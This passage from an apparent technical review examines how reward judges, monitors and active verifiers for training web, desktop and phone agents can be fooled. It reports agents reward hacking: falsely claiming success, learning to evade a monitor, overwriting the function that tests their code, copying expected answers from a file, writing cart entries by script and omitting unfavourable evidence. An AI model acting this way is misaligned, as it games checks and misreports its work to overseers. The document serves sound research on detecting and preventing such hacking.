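The increase in false successes is probably not due to chance, because the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The estimated increase is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 31. If the reviewers had found 2 and 6 false successes in only 20 runs at each stage, the percentages would have been the same, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

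The judge's acceptance rate rose by 20 percentage points, but the share of attempts that both succeeded and were accepted rose by only 6 points, from 36% to 42%. Because of sampling error, the real gain could be between almost nothing and about 12 points. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the judge accepting failed attempts, though the agent may have improved a little.

The false-positive rate rose even more sharply. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the judge never rejects a real success. Early in training, 64% of attempts fail and the judge wrongly accepts 4% of all attempts, so the false-positive rate is about 6%. Late in training, 58% fail and the judge wrongly accepts 18% of all attempts, so the rate is about 31%. The judge became about five times as likely to accept a given failure, while its precision fell only from 90% to 70%.

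Reviewers should also record how each false success occurred. If 25 of the 30 late false successes involve the wrong size of an otherwise correct product, the agent has probably found a specific flaw in the judge. If the 30 mistakes are unrelated, it is more likely that the agent's remaining errors have become harder to see. Reviewers should label each run without knowing which stage it came from and before reading the judge's explanation, so that their expectations don't influence the labels.

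An audit of this size can still miss a new exploit. If the exploit accounts for 1% of accepted runs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Larger samples take a lot of reviewer time. OSReward's annotators together spent about 47 minutes per run. At that rate, the two audits in the example would take about 157 hours, though a team that used one reviewer per run would need much less time.

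## Making the judge harder to fool

Once developers know from an audit which failures a judge accepts as successes, they can change the judge's input, combine several verdicts, train the judge on better examples, pay for a stronger model or add a second model that looks for reward hacking. Each change has drawbacks, and researchers have tested only some of them by training an agent on the resulting rewards.

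### Hiding the agent's own account

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate desktop and phone software from screenshots. Its judge, the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received the task and every screenshot but none of the agent's responses, because these could contain false claims of success. The judge evaluated each run four times, with some randomness, and the run earned a reward only if all four verdicts were positive.

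To test these choices, the researchers labelled a set of runs by hand and checked several versions of the judge against the labels. They also trained a separate agent on each version's rewards and tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in a browser, an email program and a video player.

| What the judge used | Precision | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted for every 100 real successes in the set | Agent's success after training |
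| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. When it was given the agent's responses, the judge recognised more real successes but accepted nearly twice as many failures, and the agent trained on its verdicts did worst. Voting had the opposite effects. Yang, Su and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives.

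Constant error rates might not explain this result. If the agent had succeeded in a fifth of the labelled runs, Youden's J would be about 0.51 with the responses, 0.48 without them and 0.43 with voting, the reverse of the trained agents' ranking. A likely reason is that the agent can learn to claim success more often, so the errors these claims cause grow during training. However, the true share of successes may differ from a fifth, and the gaps between the trained agents are small. In the main experiments, success rates varied by about a point between repeated tests of the same agent.

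Even with the strictest judge, some false positives probably affected the agent. Its success rate across OSWorld's 369 tasks rose from 17.7% to 20.2%. But 30 of those tasks are impossible, and the agent succeeds on them by reporting that they can't be done. Success on the other 339 rose from 11.3% to 15.8%, so success on the impossible ones must have fallen from about 90% to 70%. The researchers suggest that false positives made the agent overconfident, or that the judge had too little information about the software to recognise an impossible task.

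Sun and colleagues found in OSReward that removing the agent's text made judges less accurate, so they recommend keeping the full text history when a model labels runs for training. In ZeroGUI, removing the agent's responses made the judge more accurate, with about 92 errors for every 100 real successes instead of 119. The results may differ because the OSReward judges saw only the last five screenshots and needed the text to learn what had happened earlier, whereas the ZeroGUI judge saw every screenshot. The two projects also used different judge models and tasks.

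Which inputs to give the judge depends on how much each one reveals about the outcome and how easily the agent can use it to mislead the judge. The agent's reasoning is a good candidate for removal, since the agent can write anything there and OSReward's judges lost little accuracy without it. A record of clicks and typed text is more informative and harder to fake, because the agent has to perform the actions, but the agent can still add pointless steps that look like progress.

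*Weblica* (2026), a project that trains visual web agents, takes this middle course. Its judge, GPT-4o, receives the task, the actions and the screenshots. It agreed with people on 88% of verdicts, but this figure doesn't show how many of its errors were false positives.

Hiding the agent's final answer from the judge doesn't work when the task is to answer a question, as WebJudge's difficulty with such tasks showed. But a rubric can require the judge to check the answer against the screenshots.

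### Requiring several verdicts

Voting removes fewer errors than it would if the verdicts were independent. A single ZeroGUI verdict accepted 61.7% of real successes, so four independent verdicts would all accept only about 14% of them. The unanimous vote accepted 51.1%, which means the four verdicts on a run were usually the same. Repeated calls removed only the errors that varied between calls, and the number of accepted failures fell by about 40%.

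Combining judges built on different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three independent judges were each right 90% of the time, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time. But when Sun and colleagues took a majority vote among the top three judges in OSReward, it was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. The top judges agreed strongly with one another (a kappa of about 0.71) and tended to fail on the same difficult runs.

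At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict for 99% of the runs. Sun and colleagues take this as a reason to weight judges by confidence instead of counting votes. The figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a pool with one very lenient judge and one very strict judge will nearly always include a correct verdict. A pool of two programs, one that always answered "success" and one that always answered "failure", would reach 100%, and no weighting could make it useful.

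Asking a judge to reason for longer had similar limits. It raised the weakest model's accuracy by a few points but barely raised the strongest model's.

Requiring a unanimous vote can still help in training even if it barely improves accuracy, because it replaces some false positives with false negatives. However, the agent then learns from fewer of its successes, and in GRPO a wrongly rejected success can also discourage correct actions. Unanimity also cannot remove an error that every judge makes. It doesn't always require four calls per run, since the system can stop at the first rejection.

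### Training the judge

*WebRL* (2024) was an early web-agent project with a trained judge. The judge was an outcome reward model, which scores a whole attempt instead of single steps, and it supplied feedback where little was available. *WebRL* also generated new tasks from the agent's failed attempts and adapted the reinforcement-learning method to limit policy drift. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the success rate rose from 4.8% to 42.4% for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.1% to 43% for one based on GLM-4-9B.

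The gains do not show how much the reward model benefited from training on the agent's current attempts, because the new tasks and the training method also contributed.

Sun and colleagues built a more recent trained judge, OS-Shepherd, in versions with 9 and 35 billion parameters. They could not afford human labels for a training set about a hundred times the size of OSReward, so they had several strong models judge runs from public collections and from agents in five model families. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the runs passed, yielding 96,600 examples, each with a judge's reasoning and verdict. OpenWebRL's distilled judge, by contrast, learned from GPT-4.1 alone.

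Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the selected reasoning and verdicts. The researchers then looked for false successes (failed runs in which the agent claims to have finished) that the model judged correctly in only some attempts. They chose these runs because GRPO, the method they used to reward correct verdicts, learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted, hard set | Successes rejected, hard set |
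| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.1% | 1.1% | 85.9% | 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 25.5% | 7.6% | 63.1% | 16.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |

For an agent that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, these rates would raise the smaller judge's precision from about 38% to 61%, compared with about 67% for Claude Opus 4.8. The larger OS-Shepherd was hardly better than the smaller one, so the training data and method seem to matter more than size.

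Part of the improvement comes from the judge becoming stricter. On the hard set, the smaller judge went from accepting almost everything to accepting about two-fifths of failures, but it also began to reject a third of real successes. Its average accuracy on successes and failures rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. Sun and colleagues describe a similar shift on three other benchmarks, where OS-Shepherd caught more failures without much change in that average, though they did not isolate the effect of the second training stage there. The shift is still useful for a training reward.

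Selecting examples by agreement removes cases on which judges disagree, but keeps those on which they all make the same mistake. If every judge overlooks the wrong size in a shopping cart, the run enters the training set as a clear success, with an explanation that trains the new judge to overlook the same error. The filter also discards many ambiguous runs, where a judge most needs better examples.

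### Retraining on the current policy's runs

OS-Shepherd was trained on data from many agents, but a policy trained on its verdicts could still develop behaviors that none of those agents had. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest runs can address this, because behaviors that earn rewards become common in those runs.

Suppose that early in training, 1% of accepted runs contain a product in the wrong size. Reviewers who label 200 accepted runs will find about two examples, which may be too few to teach the judge anything. If the policy later learns to exploit the error and it appears in 30% of accepted runs, 200 labels will include about 60 examples. The judge can then learn to check the size before the mistake becomes even more common.

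The labels must come from a source that does not share the judge's error, such as a person who opens the product page or a program that reads the order. If the judge provides the labels itself, retraining only reinforces its mistakes. Reviewers need to label both false positives and the real successes that resemble them. If they label only the false positives, the judge might learn to reject all clothing orders instead of checking the size.

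Retraining the judge once may not be enough, because the agent may learn to exploit a different flaw, and reviewers will then need to label new runs. Retraining also changes the judge's standard, so the reward can fall because the judge has become stricter, even if the agent has not become worse.

### What a more accurate judge costs

The most direct remedy is a more accurate judge, but a training run needs tens of thousands of verdicts, so the cost of each one matters. Sun and colleagues report the cost of judging OSReward's 1,019 runs with each model. The last column scales these costs to the roughly 43,200 judge calls in an OpenWebRL training run.

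| Judge | Cost of 1,019 verdicts | Failures accepted | Failures accepted, hard set | Estimated cost of 43,200 verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About $100 | 11.1% | 30.3% | $4,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 12.2% | 32.3% | $1,900 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 14.0% | 42.4% | $58 |

These estimates are rough because OSReward's judges read more screenshots, and often longer runs, than OpenWebRL's judge, GPT-4.1, whose verdicts cost Yang and colleagues about $545. Sun and colleagues' own estimate of about $4,000 for 51,200 verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 also implies a lower price, around $3,400 for 43,200.

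A well-funded laboratory could pay this for one training run. The cost is a bigger obstacle when researchers repeat a run to check that the result was not chance, or when a project needs millions of verdicts. At the same price, a million verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 would cost nearly $100,000.

OS-Shepherd-9B accepts only about three percentage points more failures than Claude Opus 4.8 on ordinary runs, but 12 points more on the hard set. Training can make hard cases more common, so a cheap judge's score on ordinary runs may understate how much accuracy a developer loses by using it.

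A developer could reduce the cost by having a cheap judge read every run and an expensive one check only the runs it accepts. If the cheap judge accepted 40% of the 43,200 runs, checking them with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $1,700. A run would pass only if both judges accepted it, as in a unanimous vote, so the second check can remove false positives but can't recover real successes that the cheap judge rejects.

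### Adding a monitor

A monitor is a model that looks for signs of reward hacking while another system supplies the main reward. When the monitor flags an attempt, the trainer can subtract a penalty from its reward or exclude it from the update.

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight shopping attempts, of which one succeeds, three choose the wrong size and four fail in obvious ways. The judge wrongly accepts all three wrong-size attempts, and the monitor flags two of them. Each flagged attempt receives a penalty of 1, which is enough to cancel its reward.

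| Attempt | Advantage without a monitor | With a penalty | With exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real success | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Wrong size, not flagged | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Wrong size, flagged (2) | +1.00 | −0.58 | No effect |
| Obvious failure (4) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

The agent can learn to evade the monitor whether flagged attempts are penalised or excluded. A penalty makes the monitor part of the reward. If two attempts make the same mistake and the monitor detects only one, they get opposite advantages, so the update favours whatever made the other harder to detect. Excluding flagged attempts removes this direct comparison, but the undetected mistake still gets a larger advantage than it would without a monitor.

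Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two methods by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. They ran each setup with ten random seeds. One type of monitor was a language model that read the answer, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations.

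With a simple penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Excluding flagged attempts stopped the model from changing its activations to evade the probe, but the model could still write hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise. When the monitor was a language model, which is closer to a web agent's judge, exclusion worked no better than a penalty.

Increasing the penalty's influence on the reward generally reduced hacking, while small or infrequent penalties had little effect. But very strong penalties caused some runs to collapse into giving only incorrect answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution.

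The monitors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well they worked. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping correct labels. Those that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the model could not learn to trigger random errors. Under the 90% monitor, hacks also received an average reward of 0.8, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt.

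The real language-model monitor made errors that the policy could learn to trigger. The monitor was already instructed not to trust the policy's explanations of its own code, yet the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in monitored ones. This feature and others like it each correlated only weakly with the monitor's mistakes, so none of them explains the evasion by itself.

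Evasion also carried over to other judges. In three runs where the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three models from other developers fell by 30–34% on the same answers, although the policy had never trained against them. A vote among these models would have offered limited protection, and using one as an independent check would have missed part of the problem.

Training a monitor on the policy's own hacks worked better. The researchers let three runs exploit the loophole, labelled the results and trained a new probe on them. When they repeated the three runs with this probe, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with new random seeds, although the model's activations shifted in those runs, which lowered the probe's scores. This supports retraining a judge on current runs, but retraining requires a reliable source of labels and at least one training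 run the developer is willing to discard.

More capable monitors lost less accuracy during training, and easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, every run on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on easy ones. The researchers applied these findings to a task of writing short biographies, where the reward gave too much weight to detail and the model invented facts. Using a stronger language model with a lower threshold for flagging answers, along with easier examples, cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points.

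Even with the improved monitor, the biographies were less accurate than with a better reward. A reference text supported 11% of their claims without a monitor and 32% with the improved one. When the researchers removed the reward's extra weight on detail, the figure was 49% without any monitor. All these experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so a monitor for a web agent would probably face more varied hacks and have less reliable labels.

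## Checking the site's state instead of its appearance

Nearly all the judges and monitors described so far work from a record of the attempt. After the agent stops, a verifier can instead examine the site to find out what changed. On a supermarket's website, for example, it could open the cart and check which pack of blueberries is in it. The agent can still influence this evidence, but only by changing the site, which is harder than writing a convincing summary.

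A verifier with more access can check more. With the least access, the verifier is a second agent that can only open pages as a customer would. On a test computer, it can also read files and databases. Developers who run their own copy of a shop can write a program that reads the cart directly.

### A second agent that inspects the result

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces an active verifier for phone apps. A general language model, the reasoner, turns the original task into a short inspection task. For example, if the agent had to take a photo, the inspection task is to find the newest photo in the gallery. An evaluator agent then carries out this task on the phone, starting from wherever the first agent stopped.

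The evaluator summarises the first agent's run and its own findings as two lists of claims. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims, including any that describe the evaluator's own actions, and looks for claims that confirm or contradict each other before it gives a verdict.

This can work because inspecting a result is usually easier than producing it. On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, one agent completed 66.7% of the inspection tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. But a third of the inspections failed, and when one fails, the reasoner has little more than the recording.

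Inspecting every result is also wasteful when the recording already settles the matter. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe a verifier called VAGEN that gathers evidence in three stages:

1. It reads the task, the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent saw and did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans. If the answer is clear, the verifier stops here.
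2. Otherwise it opens the earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. If it is still unsure, it inspects the computer by operating the apps or running commands.

### Two verifiers named VeriCUA

Two groups published verifiers called VeriCUA in October 2026. *VeriCUA*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Hong Kong, focuses on what should count as evidence. Their verifier first looks at which apps, folders and databases exist, then writes a list of requirements. Rosset and colleagues got lenient criteria from a model that had already seen the run. To avoid this, the Google verifier derives every mandatory requirement from the user's instruction and uses what it has seen only to interpret the requirement and decide where to look.

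Fixed rules then turn the findings into a verdict. A single reading of lasting state, such as a saved file or a database record, can confirm a requirement, but the agent's claim to have finished cannot. The verifier marks a requirement as failed only if two separate checks contradict it. If neither condition holds, the requirement stays open, and the verifier abstains unless another mandatory requirement has failed.

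In one case, an agent asked to record a single video recorded three and reported success. Two other judges accepted the run, but Google's VeriCUA rejected it after finding all three clips in the phone's media store.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop. The judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, writes three to five checks, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Any violated check means failure, and success requires every check to be satisfied. If no check is violated but some are unresolved, a second agent, the probe, inspects those. For example, if a presentation needs notes on every slide, the probe can stop at the first slide without them.

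The judge learns from verdicts that a program can check, with a reward that also depends on whether it used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge always reaches a verdict, and is right with probability c₀ from the recording alone and c₁ after an inspection. Its expected reward is 1.7c₀ − 0.7 without the probe and c₁ − 0.3 with it, so inspecting pays when

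c₁ > 1.7c₀ − 0.4.

If inspecting the site's state would make the judge right 90% of the time, the judge should inspect it whenever the recording alone gives the judge less than about a 76% chance of being right.

### Accuracy, cost and training results

| Verifier | When it stops | Accuracy | Best judge of recordings in the same test | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRe | After one inspection, no longer than the original run | 93.7% (phone) | 88.4% | $0.063 |
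| VAGEN | When the evidence is clear, or after 30 steps | 92.9% (desktop) | 84.7% | 17.4 steps and 12 screenshots |
| Google's VeriCUA | When every mandatory requirement is settled, or at its budget | 90.5% (phone), 79.5% (desktop) | 78.4%, 73.4% | 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds (phone) |
| Trained VeriCUA, 4B | When the checks settle the verdict, or after two rounds of 15 steps | 82.0% (desktop) | 71.5% | 57% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 in the same role |

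The accuracies come from different tasks, agents and labels, so they can't be used to rank the four verifiers. Comparing active verification with judges that work from recordings is more useful. Active verification did better each time, though some of those judges were weak. For example, the one tested against Google's VeriCUA was given only the final screenshot.

Active verification also reduced false positives, the errors that matter most for training. In one of ProRe's tests, a version that only read recordings accepted about 16% of failed runs, while the full system accepted about 7%. Both rejected about 6.5% of real successes. VAGEN's published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 11%, compared with 24% for the best judge that used only recordings.

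VAGEN's accuracy is 92.9% measured against human labels, but 83.1% measured against the scripts of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. The best judge of recordings scored 78.1% against the scripts. The scripts had rejected 34 runs that both annotators considered successful, about a fifth of the scripts' rejections. A script can read the true state and still misjudge a run if its criteria for success are too narrow. For example, one script failed an agent for naming a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg" because that name wasn't on its list of accepted names.

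Google's VeriCUA has low false-positive rates (7.7% on phones and 13.9% on desktops) partly because it abstains on about a fifth of runs, which these figures count as rejections. A trainer could leave those runs out of the update instead, so that GRPO doesn't penalise a correct attempt because the evidence was missing.

Inspections add a moderate cost. ProRe costs about four to six times as much per run as the recording judges in its test, which cost 1.0 to 1.7 cents. Dai and colleagues argue that the savings cover this extra cost because a trainer needs fewer attempts to collect 1,000 correctly identified successes. But their calculation uses overall accuracy where it should use the share of real successes that the verifier accepts, and inspections left that share unchanged in the test above. The better argument for the extra cost is that inspections let fewer failures into the training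 data.

Cui and colleagues tested whether this helps an agent learn. They trained a 7-billion-parameter desktop agent with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks and varied only the source of the reward. Success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, the next-best reward source. The benchmark's scripts measured success, so these gains could not have come from persuading a judge.

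The training result for the other VeriCUA is weaker. Training an agent with its rewards raised the share of 280 desktop tasks solved at least once in four attempts from 43.9% to 47.1%. Rewards from an untrained version of the verifier raised it to 45.7%, only four tasks fewer. The trained verifier requested an inspection in just 4.3% of its decisions, so nearly all its rewards were based on recordings alone.

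Wang and colleagues report that during this training the verifier agreed with the benchmark's programs 81.4% of the time and had a false-negative rate of 4.6%. They give no false-positive rate, but these figures imply that at least 13% of all attempts were failures the verifier accepted, which is enough that an agent could learn a good deal from them.

### Inspecting a website that someone else runs

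Most of these results come from phones and desktops, where a verifier may be able to read files and settings that it couldn't read on a live shopping site. When Sun and colleagues restricted their verifier to what the phone's screen showed, it reached a decision on 45% of runs instead of 82% and recognised 57.6% of real successes instead of 87.9%. This made the verifier less useful for training but no more lenient, since it accepted three of 41 failures in both conditions.

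VAGEN depended much less on code. Its accuracy against the benchmark's labels fell by about one point without commands and scripts, and by nearly four when it couldn't operate the apps. Google's VeriCUA has a strict rule that only lasting state can confirm a requirement, so what a screen shows doesn't normally count. This probably explains part of the difference. A verifier for live sites would need a more permissive rule, such as one that accepts an order-history page loaded after the attempt.

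There is little direct evidence on websites. ProRe scored 93.5% on 46 browser tasks, compared with 87.0% for the best judges of recordings, a difference of three tasks. Google's VeriCUA judged WebArena runs only from recordings and scored 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. The trained VeriCUA inspected live copies of WebArena's sites, but it agreed with the programs on only 62.75% of 100 hard runs, slightly more than the 61.5% before training. It was trained on desktop tasks, so training on websites might help.

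Inspecting a site can also change its state. Opening an unread message marks it as read, and entering a postcode may change which products a shop offers. Wang and colleagues note that such changes prevent a second verifier from examining exactly the same result, and that repeating the agent's actions may not recreate it. For their evaluation, they kept only runs that ended the same way in six repetitions. This rule would exclude many runs on live sites, where stock and prices change.

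Google's VeriCUA guards against such changes by allowing only a fixed list of read commands and comparing the inspected data before and after. The other VeriCUA instructs its web probe never to submit, buy or delete anything. This is a weaker safeguard, because the probe can still click a button that does one of these things by mistake.

### Letting the agent collect the proof

*SmartSnap* (2025) trains the agent both to complete the task and to gather a small set of evidence that it did so. On the phone benchmark AndroidLab, the paper reports more efficient verification and a higher success rate. Because the method trains both skills together, a developer can't simply attach it to an existing agent.

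An agent that expects to have to prove its work has a reason to return to the cart and check that the blueberries are there, whereas an ordinary recording may end before any page shows the result.

But the agent being evaluated also chooses what evidence to leave out. Suppose it missed the $3.99 pack and bought the one at $5.49. It could submit genuine screenshots of the cart and the top of the search results, and neither would show the judge that a cheaper pack existed. If leaving out evidence earns rewards, training will encourage it. The judge could reduce this risk by requiring particular evidence, such as the full list sorted by price. A trainer could also have a second agent inspect a random sample of runs, so that leaving out evidence sometimes fails to earn a reward.

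### Sites built so that programs can read them

Developers can avoid the access problem by building the site themselves. REAL recreates eleven popular websites, such as Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn. According to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), REAL starts from fixed snapshots and checks the resulting state with scripts, while a language model uses a rubric to grade open-ended questions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes ten purpose-built sites with 1,800 tasks. Each task starts from a fixed seed, so the same actions always produce the same state and the same verdict. Developers can therefore recreate the end of a run and recheck it.

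A program can check the agent's output without checking the site's state. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, attributes false positives on long tasks to graders that check only the final output. If a task also requires a booking, a correct final answer doesn't show that the agent made it.

A program that checks the site's state does not always give a better reward than a language model, because the check may be badly written. *WAREX* (2025), which tests how web agents cope with unreliable conditions, used REAL's language-model evaluator for all 112 tasks because it was more accurate than the hard-coded check of data stored in the browser.

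Replicas also leave out much of what makes the live web difficult. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's simulated sites because product listings and review counts on live sites change often, but an agent trained only on these stable copies gets no practice with such changes.

### Programs for some criteria and a judge for the rest

Many tasks have some requirements that a program can check and others that need judgement. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI handles this for office tasks such as spreadsheets and financial reports. Experts write a rubric, and developers write programs to check every criterion that a program can evaluate accurately. A language model judges the other criteria after an expert has confirmed that it receives the right inputs. Before using a new program, the developers run it on a deliberately defective result to make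 sure the score falls. Scale sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that verifiers need this much work.

A test by Shi and colleagues shows why it is useful to try grading programs on a defective result. Coding models had written 603 programs, all of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. The researchers then changed the most important number in the answers to 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs for those tasks gave the altered answer a failing grade. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged it with many minor criteria.

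A gate fixes this averaging problem by setting the whole score to zero if an attempt fails a required condition. Without a gate, an attempt with the wrong main figure and neat formatting can outscore a correct attempt with a formatting fault. Attempts that pass the gate can still earn partial credit on the remaining criteria.

The judge scored three identical copies of one output at 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave credit for charts that weren't in its input, even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them.

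Shi and colleagues report that the programs and the judge agreed on 99.5% of the criteria that the judge had passed. This figure excludes the criteria that the judge had failed, so it doesn't show whether the programs were too lenient.

Checking programs also gave agents new ways to cheat. Some weak checks gave blank templates or unedited files more than 80% of the marks. In another task, an agent skipped the analysis, opened the file with the expected answers and copied them into its report. The reference answers for a state check have to be stored where the agent can't reach them.

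### The blueberries under a cart check

As a hypothetical example, suppose the blueberry shop is a replica that empties the cart before every attempt. A program looks up the cheapest organic pack in stock, then checks that the cart contains exactly one of that pack and nothing else.

| What the agent did | Cart check | Is the verdict right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added the $5.49 pack and called it the cheapest | Fail | Yes |
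| Clicked "Add to cart", but the shop ignored the click | Fail | Yes |
| Added the $3.99 pack and a melon | Fail | Yes |
| Added the $3.99 pack but told the user it cost $2.99 | Pass | No, the report is false |
| Added the $3.99 pack and changed the saved delivery address | Pass | No, the user didn't ask for that |
| Added the pack with the lowest price per kilo | Fail | Depends on what "cheapest" meant |
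| Added the $3.99 pack without comparing prices | Pass | Yes, but the agent was lucky |

The first three rows include failures that a judge reviewing recordings can easily miss. The program misses the false price and the changed address because it reads only the cart. Comparing the whole account before and after the attempt would reveal the changed address, and a judge could catch the false price by comparing the agent's final answer with the price in the database. The task itself has to specify what "cheapest" means. The lucky choice would still earn a full reward, so the trainer should vary the products and prices until guessing rarely works.

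If the shop keeps the cart in the browser and the agent can run scripts there, the agent could write the expected entry without shopping. Checking the shop's server instead would make cheating harder.

On a real supermarket's site, a second agent, rather than a program, would have to check the site's state. It could open the cart in the same account, repeat the search and sort the results by price. That would reveal an empty cart or an extra melon, but a price may have changed since the attempt. The second agent would need a screenshot of the sorted list from the original run to tell a bad choice from a later discount.
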